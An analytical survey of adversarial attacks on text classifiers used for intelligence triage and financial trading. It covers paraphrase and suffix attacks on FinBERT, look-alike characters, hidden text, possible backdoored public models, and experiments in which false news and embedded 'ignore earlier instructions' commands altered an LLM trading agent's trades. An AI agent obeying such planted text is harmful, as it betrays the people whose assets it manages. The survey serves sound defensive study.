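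Secrecy gave a model little protection in one experiment with an image classifier that was 73 percent accurate. An attacker with a perfect copy of the classifier could cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute, could still cut it to 18 percent.

The attack was much harder to carry out outside the computer. The researchers attached printed patterns to a jeep and drove it through open country while a drone filmed from above. Such patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but on the jeep they stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them.

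Simple distortions also reduced accuracy more than a calculated adversarial change did in a test of a program that identifies speakers by voice. The program was right 82 percent of the time on Mandarin recordings. The adversarial change lowered this to 70 percent, ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and a slightly reduced sampling rate, which listeners did not notice, lowered it to 32 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sensible enemy would choose the easier method.

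These studies tested no text, so their conclusions apply only partly to text classifiers. The main obstacle in the jeep experiment doesn't arise with written messages, because a misspelt word arrives exactly as its author typed it, regardless of weather or distance. It remains for spoken messages, which transcription software must convert to text before they reach the classifier. Translation software might also correct a misspelling before the classifier receives the text.

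A second obstacle is access to the text. An enemy who wanted to misspell "field hospital" in the invented report would need to reach it on the service's network. As Zhang and colleagues point out, someone with that access could do more destructive things. They could delete the report, for example. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, similarly argue that once attackers have access to a system, a conventional cyberattack is often more practical than a mathematical one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first protection against probably most adversarial attacks.

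The threat is more realistic when the opponent writes the text, as with intercepted messages, forum posts and local news. The opponent still needs to know which words to change. The ranking in the NATO experiment depended on information about the classifier, and a foreign army does not see the scores from an intelligence service's classifier. It could train a substitute using BERT and declassified documents, which are both freely available. That approach worked well for RAND's images but may work less well for text, since the synonym edits that Jin and colleagues prepared on other networks seldom misled BERT.

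Planted notes and flawed arguments can mislead large language models even when the attacker has little or no access to the target. The RAND report, from December 2022, predates the use of such models for triage, so its point that attacks require a lot of knowledge is weaker for a service that now sorts documents with one. But an opponent's soldiers can't easily put a paragraph of bad reasoning into an order that their own side has to follow. They are more likely to agree on code words, which defeat both the classifier and the analyst.

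An opponent could also attack a classifier through its developers' supply chain, because many developers start with a public model and adapt it to secret material. According to Smith and Ingram, researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Those files carried ordinary malware, but someone could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. An opponent could then use that phrase without ever seeing the model's scores.

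*Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which advises NATO, is less reassuring than RAND. It argues that armed forces will use AI where opponents have the time, energy and ability to construct adversarial attacks. This is a fair objection to any estimate based on what ordinary criminals would bother to do, but it concerns motive and resources and does not address RAND's finding that cheaper methods often work better.

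Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, so their scepticism does not extend to flooding. Flooding is easiest in open sources such as forums, where anyone can post, but a service that used only trusted sources would lose early warnings. Shafee and colleagues cite earlier research that found posts about a flaw on Twitter up to 148 days before the official database listed it. They expect national security teams to accept more doubtful sources than a bank or hospital would, which exposes those teams to more fakes.

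No adversary has been publicly confirmed to have evaded an intelligence service's classifier by perturbing a text. Public discussion relies on experiments and on exercises such as the Atlantic Council's study of how opponents might counter military AI, which used interviews, a workshop and scenarios. The nearest real events involve fabricated reports. Criminals have repeatedly advertised stolen data that turned out to be invented or recycled, and Shafee and colleagues describe how such claims entered threat feeds before anyone had checked them. People also believed those claims, so these cases do not show a weakness specific to neural networks.

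The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence of safety. A service that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, and it might never discover a successful one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that AI was until recently too weak to analyse complex intelligence reliably. If that is right, opponents have had little reason to attack it, but they will have more reason as services come to depend on it.

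Classifiers also make serious mistakes when no opponent interferes. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three large language models on 350 threat reports of realistic length. The models performed poorly, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident, and neither worked examples nor further training fully fixed these problems. Newer models may well do better, but a service that finds a relevant report among the rejected ones should probably consider ordinary error before enemy interference.

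## Errors in the monitoring of financial news and posts

Financial news is easier to study than intelligence reports because both the headlines and the subsequent prices are public. Researchers can measure how often a classifier mislabels headlines, then use past prices to estimate what those errors would have cost. Errors are easy to induce, at least in small models, but their cost is much less certain. The most dangerous text may be a false report whose content the classifier labels correctly.

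### Good news in other words

Many experiments target FinBERT, a version of BERT trained further to label financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. It is small and takes little compute, so a fund can run it on every headline it receives. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to paraphrase financial sentences and mislead both FinBERT and FinGPT, a larger open model for financial tasks.

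Johnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reviews the version of this work that appeared in a journal in 2026. GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence, and the researchers ranked them by a ratio. If $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ the paraphrase, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to GPT-4o}}{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to the target model}}$$

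Suppose GPT-4o scores two paraphrases at 0.95, while the target model scores one at 0.93 and the other at 0.60. Dividing GPT-4o's score by the target model's gives ratios of 1.02 and 1.58. The attack selects the paraphrase with the higher ratio because the target model represents it as a different statement. The researchers tested up to three paraphrases per sentence, after GPT-4o had confirmed that the sentiment was the same.

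Johnsen calls this a black-box attack because it needs no gradients, while Leippold and Turetken call it white-box. The ratio does depend on the target model's embeddings, which an attacker can compute for a public model such as FinBERT but not for a fund's private model.

On the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of about 5,000 sentences from financial news, the paraphrases cut FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2 to 71.0 percent and FinGPT's from 99.2 to 78.5 percent. Both models had been trained on this collection, so their high original scores partly reflected familiarity with its wording. On two collections that were new to FinBERT, the paraphrases changed FinBERT's label for 54 and 50 percent of the sentences. FinGPT's rates were in the low forties.

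Many of the errors involved words that show direction, such as "rose" and "fell". When a paraphrase gave the old and new figures without such a word, the models often failed to account for which was larger. FinBERT classified a loss that "narrowed" as good news, but a loss that "fell" as bad news. It also treated a forecast that sales would "fall between" two amounts as negative. Missing or misleading verbs can't explain every error. One of Johnsen's examples paraphrases "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" to say that profit "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". A model can label this paraphrase neutral even though "increased" and "up" both show direction.

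GPT-4o both wrote and approved the paraphrases, and human readers might reject some of them. But GPT-4o can rewrite a whole sentence, so it doesn't have to replace a single word with a poor synonym.

The harm an error does also depends on its direction. FinGPT's wrong labels tended to be neutral. On financial tweets, 35 percent of its positive labels became neutral, and fewer than 11 percent became negative. FinBERT's positive labels became negative more often. A fund that trades on these labels might skip a purchase because of a wrong neutral label, but a wrong negative label could make it bet against a company with good results. Johnsen therefore considers FinGPT safer than the raw rates suggest. This advantage is smaller for a risk department that uses the classifier to find bad news, because it would miss a bad headline labelled neutral.

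News agencies also word the same results differently without trying to mislead anyone. So such errors must occur in ordinary use, though less often than in the experiment, which chose the most damaging of 25 paraphrases.

### The 93.4 percent attack

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ChameleonAttack, a program that misled the classifier FinBERT in up to 93.4 percent of attempts by adding text to the end of a sentence. Because tokens can't change gradually, the program represents each added token as a weighted mixture of the entire vocabulary and adjusts the weights smoothly. As the attack improves, the program forces each mixture towards a single token. The resulting text looks like gibberish, so a language model rewrites it as fluent English.

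The 93.4 percent success rate, for FinBERT on positive financial tweets, is the highest of 32 results. The other 31, which cover four models and three collections of text, range from 84.5 to 93.3 percent. Most of this success comes from the search. When Liu and colleagues used a random string instead of searching for one and kept the rewriting step, the success rate on the PhraseBank fell from 92.5 to 12.3 percent.

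The study's weak point is that the altered texts may not mean the same as the originals. If the added words mention a loss, a positive sentence may stop being positive, and the classifier would be right to change its label. The evidence that meaning survived is an average embedding similarity of 0.85, and a language model, not a person, rated how natural the texts were. The comparison with older attacks is also hard to interpret. TextFooler succeeded against FinBERT only about 7 percent of the time in this study, but it misled BERT on most news items in Jin and colleagues' tests. The two teams probably ran it under very different rules.

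ChameleonAttack also needs access to the target model's internals, which rules out most attacks on a fund's private system. Its results are best taken as a worst case for a public model that a fund uses unchanged.

### Bad news that still scores as good

FinBERT can also keep the same label when a sentence's financial meaning changes. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to replace a key financial term with its supposed opposite, such as "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost", while keeping names and numbers the same. FinBERT kept its original label for 288 of 317 sentences, or 91 percent.

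FinBERT labelled a sentence about the Finnish company Neste Oil's operating profit rising from 112 to 145 million euros as positive, and kept that label when "operating cost" replaced "operating profit". It also labelled a headline about falling earnings at the Austrian postal service as negative, and kept that label when the headline was changed to be about falling losses. But it changed its label from positive to negative when a growing profit at the design company Marimekko became a growing loss.

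Cioboata and Bildea count an attack as successful when the label stays the same, whereas the usual criterion is that the label changes. Their edited sentences are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the edits would mislead a human reader too. The experiment is more useful as a test of comprehension, though it probably overstates FinBERT's failure. "Cost" is not really the opposite of "revenue", and a growing company's costs often rise along with its sales. FinBERT had also labelled four of the original sentences neutral, and some of those may have deserved to stay neutral after the edits. FinBERT was the only sentiment classifier tested, so the 91 percent figure does not show how newer models would perform.

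FinBERT seems to give too much weight to verbs such as "rose" and "fell" and too little to the noun they describe, which also fits the paraphrase results. Broken tokens are not the cause, since 96 percent of the replacements left the number of tokens unchanged. Overweighting the verb would explain why FinBERT changes its label when a loss "fell" instead of "narrowed", but keeps it when a rising profit becomes a rising cost. Training it to react less to wording in general might reduce the first error and increase the second.

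### From a wrong label to a wrong trade

A wrong label costs a fund money only if it changes a trade and the new trade does worse than the original would have. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced errors through to their effect on trading results. Their main target was StockNet, a model that uses Twitter posts and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day.

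An attacker on Twitter can't edit other people's posts but can quote them. Xie and colleagues therefore left the genuine posts in place and added a copy of one with a single word changed. For example, a post about the mining company BHP mentioned details of a planned spin-off that were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed StockNet's prediction from a rise to a fall.

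The attacks targeted only predictions that StockNet had got right. The added post reversed 16.8 percent of those predictions when gradients were used to choose the post, the word and its replacement, compared with 4.5 percent when the choices were random. Calculating the choices made less difference against another model, FinLSTM, where random choices reversed 11.9 percent of correct predictions and the better of two searches reversed 19.7 percent.

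Xie and colleagues then simulated an investor who followed StockNet's predictions for about two years, starting with \$10,000. The portfolio fell to \$7,500 without the attack and to \$4,300 with it. Even the best models of this kind correctly predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day only about 60 percent of the time. Many of their predictions are probably close to the decision threshold, where a small change in the input can reverse them. The simulation covered only one period of market history, so a few large trades could account for much of the difference between the two results.

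In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a system that traded shares in ten large American companies, using price forecasts and FinBERT's scores for news headlines. In a simulation over 14 months of real prices, from February 2024 to April 2025, it earned 19.2 percent on \$1 million. They repeated the simulation thousands of times, each time letting an attacker alter one company's headlines on a single day.

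One attack replaced letters in the company's name with look-alike Cyrillic characters, so the software could not identify the company in the headline. The other added the words "losses and layoffs" in a web-page format that hid them from human readers but left them readable to software that processes the page's code.

| | Look-alike characters | Invisible text |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on altered headlines | 99.1% not matched to the company | 65.6% changed between positive and negative |
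| Average change in 14-month return | −3.7 percentage points | −3.2 percentage points |
| Worst case | −17.7 percentage points | −17.7 percentage points |

About 10 percent of unaltered headlines also went unmatched, so the look-alike characters did not cause every failure, but their effect was still nearly total. The 17.7-point loss was in the return over the whole 14 months, although Rizvani and colleagues' abstract describes it as a fall in annual returns.

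Both worst cases involved Tesla headlines on February 28, 2024. Using look-alike characters in NVIDIA's headlines the next day instead raised the final return by 4.6 points. Changing an early trade in the simulation alters how much money is available for later ones, and the difference can grow for more than a year. Changing a single trade that February for reasons other than an attack might have had an equally large effect. The average loss of three to four points is therefore a better guide to the risk than the maximum loss.

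The simulated attack covered only one day, but it assumed an attacker who could alter every headline about the chosen company, such as all nine about NVIDIA on August 1, 2024. A dishonest editor could alter one outlet's headline, but changing all nine would probably require access to the fund's news feed. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside a professional news vendor very unlikely.

Investors who collect their own headlines from websites are more exposed. The researchers examined four popular collection tools and found that only one removed hidden text and none converted look-alike characters by default. They also invited 83 people who work in financial technology to take a survey, and 27 responded. Sixteen said that outside data providers prepare the news their organisations use. Twenty-four thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system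 into a bad trade, though they were giving an opinion about risk rather than reporting incidents.

Some larger models handled the look-alike characters better. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, matched 88 percent of altered headlines to the right company, because it could recognise and correct the Cyrillic letters. GPT-5 matched 50 percent and GPT-4o-mini 14 percent.

### The false report from the Associated Press

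Software that saw and understood text exactly as a careful reader does would defeat all of these attacks, but it would not have helped on April 23, 2013, when hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted, "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated \$136 billion in value within three minutes. Xie and colleagues put the time at 60 seconds.

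The hackers fabricated the report rather than perturbing a true text, and they posted it from one of the most trusted accounts in journalism. A trading program that sold shares had interpreted the post correctly, just as a person would. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved, so the episode can't show how much of the fall was due to software.

### False news and trading agents

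Wang and Saxena measured how a trading agent responds to a short text added to its news feed. The agent used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American stocks, given recent prices, technical indicators and the feed. They counted the attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. In 150 runs without an added text, the agent's decisions never changed.

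False news and market claims succeeded in 62 percent of 3,750 attempts, and embedded commands, such as one to ignore earlier instructions, succeeded in 14 percent of 3,000. A command to abandon the trading policy set out in the agent's own instructions conflicts with those instructions, but a false report does not, because acting on news is part of the policy.

Wang and Saxena's 14 percent rate is not a general measure of resistance to embedded instructions. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, similar commands reversed most of the correct answers given by the decision model Jev. Wang and Saxena did not refine their commands to suit the target, and a quarter of the commands tried to misuse tools that their agent did not have. Excluding that quarter raises the rate to 16 percent.

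Specific events were the most effective kind of false information.

| Kind of false information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented readings of market indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that the mood has turned | 50.7% |

Two reports of about 30 words each changed the agent's decision on all 15 shares every time. One said that a chief executive had been arrested, and the other that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The agent seemed to judge such reports by how official they sounded. Removing either the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100 percent to zero, although this test covered one share and five runs per version.

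The agent's existing plans also mattered. Invented indicator readings changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12 percent when it had planned to buy. It could compare the invented readings with the real ones, which already supported the purchase, but it had nothing to check the report of an arrest against.

### Why better reading is not enough

If the chief executive really had been arrested, selling the shares might have been the right decision. But a filter that examines only the text must give the same score to a true report and a false one with identical wording.

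A competent forger can make false reports so similar to real ones that a filter that blocks the false reports also blocks many real ones. Suppose a fund receives 200 genuine urgent reports and two false ones in a year, and the false reports are worded like typical genuine ones. A filter strict enough to stop one of the two false reports would also stop about 100 of the genuine ones, which is half of the news the fund bought the system to catch.

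A better model can reject claims that contradict other parts of its input. The invented indicator readings in Wang and Saxena's test never misled GPT-4o, because its input included the real readings. The reports of an arrest and a resignation still changed 93 percent of its decisions. Those two reports did not change GPT-5's decisions on two shares in which it had no position, but they changed its decisions 33 to 100 percent of the time on three shares it was betting would rise. The invented indicators also misled GPT-5 in 60 percent of runs. This comparison used only five shares and three runs of each attack.

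These figures may be too low, because the researchers labelled the false text as adversarial. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but the same items changed 46 percent of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. The unlabelled items changed 60 to 72 percent of decisions by three models from OpenAI and Google. A newer model might hesitate more often, but it would still need evidence from outside the text, such as confirmation of the report's source.

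Improving a classifier's ability to interpret financial text can even increase the danger from false reports. A false report of losses might not affect a classifier that doesn't distinguish profit from loss, but a classifier that interprets the report correctly will respond as if the losses were real.

### When a changed decision loses no money

Wang and Saxena also ran their agent on six shares over two months of real prices, with \$10,000 in cash and the ability to borrow another \$10,000. The attacker controlled whether the agent bought or sold, but the resulting profit or loss depended on how the market moved. A single false report made little difference to the final balance. Adding false good news every day raised it by an average of \$1,309 compared with no attack, mostly because shares in the chipmaker Micron rose. Daily false bad news lowered it by an average of \$309.

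In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between an attack's effect on decisions and its effect on returns. Their program distorted real financial news to mislead an agent trading Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023. It changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67 percent), but the return fell only from 23.5 to 22.3 percent. Three rival programs changed 9 to 13 decisions and raised the return to between 40 and 53 percent. The sample is small, and AutoRedTrader also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Still, the results make it hard to treat an attack success rate as an estimate of financial loss.

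### What the simulations leave out

All four trading simulations replay recorded prices, so the simulated orders don't move the market and no other trader reacts to the false or altered news. In 2013, other traders' reaction caused the damage. An agent that sold during the fall in prices and bought back after the correction would have lost money by buying back at a higher price. The simulations leave out this loss because recorded prices don't fall in response to the false or altered news.

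Wang and Saxena are most worried about many agents reacting at once. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar services. In the two-month test, each false report led the agent to trade about \$16,000 of shares. A thousand such agents would trade \$16 million, which could move the price of a rarely traded share but would hardly affect Apple's. Nobody knows how many agents read the same feeds, and the researchers do not say how many it would take to disturb a market. The agents also might not act together, since the four models in the test with ordinary-looking headlines changed their decisions at different rates, and real customers would give their agents different instructions.

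The simulations also provide little evidence about funds that compare several news sources. Wang and Saxena surrounded a false report with up to 240 other headlines, and the report still changed every decision. But those headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the report. A real fund might notice that only one outlet had reported the arrest of a well-known executive. Rizvani and colleagues ruled out such a comparison by altering every headline about the company.

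Several agents reading the same feed cannot replace several sources. When Wang and Saxena had three analyst agents debate before a fourth made the trade, the analysts persuaded one another, and the false information changed 74 percent of decisions, almost the same share as with a single agent. When the three analysts instead worked separately and an additional agent combined their assessments for the trader, the rate fell to 9 percent.

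None of the simulations includes a person who can question an order. Traders on a supervised desk in 2013 had perhaps three minutes to doubt the report from the Associated Press, and an automatic agent can trade much sooner. Rizvani and colleagues' system is slower because it selects trades at the end of one day and places them when the market opens the next. Staff could have inspected the headlines overnight, but they would have seen nothing wrong with them.

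### Company reports written for machines

A company writes its own press releases and annual reports, so it can influence a classifier's score without breaking into a news feed or imitating a trusted source. It can run a draft through FinBERT, which anyone can download, and revise the wording until the score improves. *Sentiment spin* (Leippold, 2023) describes companies as already adapting their language and disclosures to AI readers. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as a clearer layout that helps software find the right figures, so the trend alone is not evidence of deception.

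The easiest systems to mislead use dictionaries, which are lists of positive and negative words, and score a text by counting the words from each list. Dictionaries remain common in finance because people can see how they work. Leippold used GPT-3 to reword negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank and misled dictionary methods almost 99 percent of the time. For instance, "Norvale Foods reported heavy losses" could become "Norvale Foods spent far more than it earned". An investor would understand both, but "losses" is on the negative list, while the new version may contain no listed negative words.

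FinBERT reacts differently to a loss that "narrowed" and one that "fell", which suggests that careful wording could influence this neural classifier as well as dictionary-based methods. Johnsen points out that a company could easily weaken or reverse the sentiment signal in its own announcements, and that investor relations departments exist to shape how people read a company's words.

Wording a report to suit a classifier is hard to call an attack if every statement in the report is true. Companies have always preferred mild words for bad results, and experienced analysts allow for that, but a company can now measure a draft's effect on a common classifier before publishing it. Look-alike characters or invisible text would be much harder to defend as a matter of style. Rizvani and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that a dishonest company might use such tricks to keep analysts' search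 software from finding bad news in its filings, but they give no example of a company doing so.

### Traders' messages

None of the financial experiments described here used the employee emails and chats that banks and brokers scan for misconduct. Firms have good reasons not to share these messages, which contain client information and possible evidence of crimes. IOSCO's surveillance figures give numbers of regulators and don't measure errors. Any estimate of the errors made in scanning employee messages therefore has to rely on experiments with other kinds of text.

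Traders type quickly and abbreviate heavily, which would cause more errors in a small classifier trained on tidy text than in a large language model. Missing a change of meaning may be a more serious error. For example, "Don't sell before the announcement" and "sell before the announcement" differ by one word, but only one of them may be evidence of insider dealing.

An employee who wants to avoid detection can agree on a code word or make a phone call. Since 2021, American regulators have fined many banks and brokers because staff discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms did not record. Even an accurate classifier could not have flagged those messages, because it would not have received them.

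Messages that deserve investigation are hard to find because almost all messages are innocent. Suppose a bank's employees send 100,000 messages a day, of which ten deserve investigation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent messages produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the compliance staff can read only 200 flagged messages a day, the bank will have to raise the decision threshold. The classifier might still flag an explicit offer of inside information, but it would probably miss a message such as "same as last Thursday, after the close".

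## What happens when relevant information is missed

When a triage classifier misses more relevant texts, the number of alerts barely changes. Suppose an intelligence service collects 100,000 texts a day, of which 50 are relevant. Its classifier has a recall of 95 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Then a new transcription program starts misspelling the names of military units, and recall falls to 70 percent.

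| Per day | Recall 95% | Recall 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant texts flagged | 47.5 | 35 |
| Relevant texts missed | 2.5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 999.5 | 999.5 |
| Total alerts | 1,047 | 1,034.5 |
| Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.998% | 98.986% |

Missed texts rise sixfold, while alerts fall by 12.5, or about 1.2 percent. About 95 percent of the alerts were false alarms to begin with, and the fall in recall leaves those untouched. Ordinary variation easily covers the difference. If each irrelevant text has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, the standard deviation of the daily number is

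$$\sqrt{99{,}950 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 31$$

An engineer who knew the exact long-run average would need about 25 days of counts to distinguish a drop of 12.5 in the daily count from noise. By then the service would have missed about 300 more texts than usual. An extra 1,250 irrelevant texts a day would hide the drop completely.

Analysts who open every alert have a better signal, because the number they confirm as relevant falls from 47.5 to 35. But they would also confirm about 35 alerts on a quiet day, when a classifier with 95 percent recall receives only 37 relevant texts. To distinguish missed texts from a quiet day, someone has to read a sample of the rejected texts.

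A classifier can look better than it is if people check only the documents it flags. In *Exploratory Analysis of Highly Heterogeneous Document Collections*, Maiya, Thompson and colleagues (2013) searched 30,128 files from the hard drives of about 11 people for material on an unnamed military technology. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine (an older, non-neural method), flagged 18 files, all of them relevant. Two analysts using keyword searches found the same 18 and seven more, which a subject expert confirmed. One of the seven was a five-sentence email that the expert considered critical.

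Recall was therefore 72 percent, close to the degraded system in the table, although the classifier raised no false alarms. Maiya and colleagues attribute most of the misses to a shortage of training material, which included only 51 relevant examples. The estimate is rough because it is based on 25 files, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 88 percent. It could also be lower, because the researchers only estimated that the remaining files were irrelevant.

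### Setting the threshold by cost

How low a service should set its decision threshold depends on what a miss and a false alarm each cost. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that are relevant, $M$ the share of relevant texts that the classifier misses, and $F$ the share of irrelevant texts that it flags. If a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm $C_F$, the expected cost per text is

$$C_M\,\pi M + C_F\,(1-\pi)F$$

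If a false alarm wastes one unit of an analyst's time and a miss does as much harm as 500 false alarms, the errors in the table add up to about 2,250 units a day at 95 percent recall and 8,500 at 70 percent.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single text. If the text is relevant with probability $p$, rejecting it costs $pC_M$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-p)C_F$. Flagging is cheaper when

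$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.002. A threshold of 0.50 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. The invented service applied a threshold of 0.70 to the call about the bridging company. That would be right only if a false alarm were more than twice as bad as a miss, which is hard to defend for reports of troop movements.

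That criticism assumes that the scores are true probabilities, but often they aren't. Engineers commonly train a classifier on a collection with a far higher share of relevant texts than a normal day's intake, which pushes the scores up. The service would have to compare scores with outcomes before using the formula.

The harm caused by a missed text is also hard to estimate. Most misses are probably harmless, but a few could lead to deaths, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

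### Capping the rate of missed texts

The Neyman-Pearson approach, named after two statisticians, does not require a price for a miss. The service chooses the highest miss rate it will accept, $\alpha$, and then looks for the classifier with the fewest false alarms that stays within it:

$$\text{minimise } F \quad \text{subject to} \quad M \le \alpha$$

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, recommend this for social media that a government censors or fills with propaganda. Their argument starts from the ideal classifier under the expected-cost formula, which flags a text $x$ when

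$$\frac{f_R(x)}{f_I(x)} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here $f_R(x)$ measures how common texts like $x$ are among relevant texts, and $f_I(x)$ measures how common they are among irrelevant ones. With the costs above and 50 relevant texts in 100,000, the right-hand side is about 4. If a censor deletes half of the relevant texts before anyone collects them, the right-hand side doubles to about 8, so the classifier becomes stricter and misses a larger share of the relevant texts that remain. Added propaganda has a similar effect because it increases the number of irrelevant texts. An outsider who doesn't know how much the censor removed can't correct for the deletions.

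The cap avoids this problem because $M$ depends only on relevant texts and $F$ only on irrelevant ones, so a change in the proportion of relevant texts affects neither.

To cap the share of relevant texts that a classifier misses, engineers set aside some relevant texts, score them with the trained classifier and choose a threshold that nearly all of them pass. With 59 texts, they can set the threshold at the lowest score. That threshold would miss more than 5 percent of relevant texts only if none of the 59 came from the lowest-scoring 5 percent, and the chance of that is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 percent. A cap of 1 percent with the same confidence needs 299 texts, and a service may not have that many for a rare kind of report.

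Xia and colleagues tested the approach on 2012 posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Experts labeled 4,579 posts found by a keyword search for strikes, and 774 concerned real strikes. Many of the others were irrelevant because Chinese speakers also say that a broken phone has gone on strike. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier, none of them a neural network, with and without a 20 percent cap on misses. They simulated censorship by making relevant posts scarcer in the training data than in the test data.

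| Training method | Relevant posts missed | Irrelevant posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67–100% | 0–5% |
| Ordinary, imitated censorship | 78–100% | 0–3% |
| 20% cap | 17–20% | 37–77% |
| 20% cap, imitated censorship | 15–18% | 41–85% |

The cap held on average for all five classifiers, but they raised many false alarms. Xia and colleagues consider the burden of a second round of screening insignificant. That may be true for a few thousand posts, but flagging 37 percent of the irrelevant texts in the worked example would produce about 37,000 false alarms a day. These five classifiers had only five topic scores to go on for each post, so a better classifier would raise fewer. On a second set of posts, about corruption, tightening the cap from 20 to 10 percent at least doubled every classifier's false-alarm rate.

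Xia and colleagues also assume that censorship changes how many relevant posts survive, but not how people word them. Perturbations break that assumption. If writers misspell "strike" to get past the censor, their posts no longer resemble the ones the engineers set aside, and the real miss rate can exceed the cap without anyone noticing. The guarantee would cover misspelt posts only if the engineers had set aside posts like them.

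### Misspelt names and a late translation

Official inquiries have documented several cases in which American agencies overlooked or delayed relevant information. Of the three below, two involved searches for names in databases and one involved a wait for translation, but none involved a neural network.

On November 18, 2009, a Nigerian man told officers at the US embassy in Abuja that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, might have fallen under the influence of extremists. According to a White House review (2010), the State Department checked whether the son had a US visa, but at first wrongly believed he did not because his name had been misspelled. On December 25 he boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb, which caught fire but did not explode.

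Investigators disagreed about how much the misspelling mattered. The White House reviewers thought that officials would have revoked the visa only after placing Abdulmutallab on a watchlist, which would have required analysts to connect his father's warning with fragments of intelligence that the government already held. The reviewers blamed weak analysis, unclear responsibility for following up leads, and shortcomings in the watchlisting system, rather than a failure to share information.

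The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, beginning with the attacker's visa. The senators said the State Department could have revoked it without waiting for the intelligence agencies. They also thought that a search by passport number, or one that tolerated different spellings, would probably have found the visa. They faulted a CIA office for a name search too limited to find the key reports. But they acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, since those reports had been among thousands and other threats had seemed more pressing.

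The second case began in March 2011, when Russia's security service warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev. Two years later, he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG, 2014) and three other government watchdogs reviewed how the agencies had handled the warning. FBI agents placed an alert for Tsarnaev in the border database under his correct name and date of birth, then closed their assessment in June 2011 after finding no link to terrorism. In September, the Russians sent the CIA essentially the same warning. The resulting watchlist entry spelled his name "Tsarnayev", gave wrong dates of birth, and appeared in the border database as four separate records.

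When Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012, the system identified him as a possible subject of interest, but border officers did not review his record because he ranked low among that evening's passengers of concern. The list had almost 100 other names, according to Techdirt's *Boston Bombing Suspect Avoided CIA, FBI Because His Last Name Was Misspelled*. By the time he returned in July, the FBI's alert no longer appeared on the screens of the officers who inspect arriving passengers.

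The watchlist alert was still active. It required officers to detain him "whether or not the officer believes there is an exact match", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Boston* (2014). But the software apparently did not link the misspelt record to him, so the officer never saw the instruction and let him in.

The committee's majority staff blamed the inaccurate record and the differences between the alerts, and argued that closer scrutiny of Tsarnaev on his return might have prevented the bombing. DOJ OIG and the other watchdogs instead attributed his easy entry to border procedures and the display setting of the FBI's alert. They found that the agencies had generally followed their rules, and considered it impossible to know what different decisions would have achieved. They also noted that telling the watchlist's managers about the closed FBI assessment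 might have led them to remove Tsarnaev from the list.

The FBI pointed out to the watchdogs that there is no standard way to write Cyrillic names in Roman letters. Within a month of the bombing, the border agency had fully deployed software that regularises Russian names. Such software would also have to handle scanning errors. In the machine-readable copy of the watchdogs' report, "Tsarnaev" often appears as "Tsamaev" because "rn" was misread as "m".

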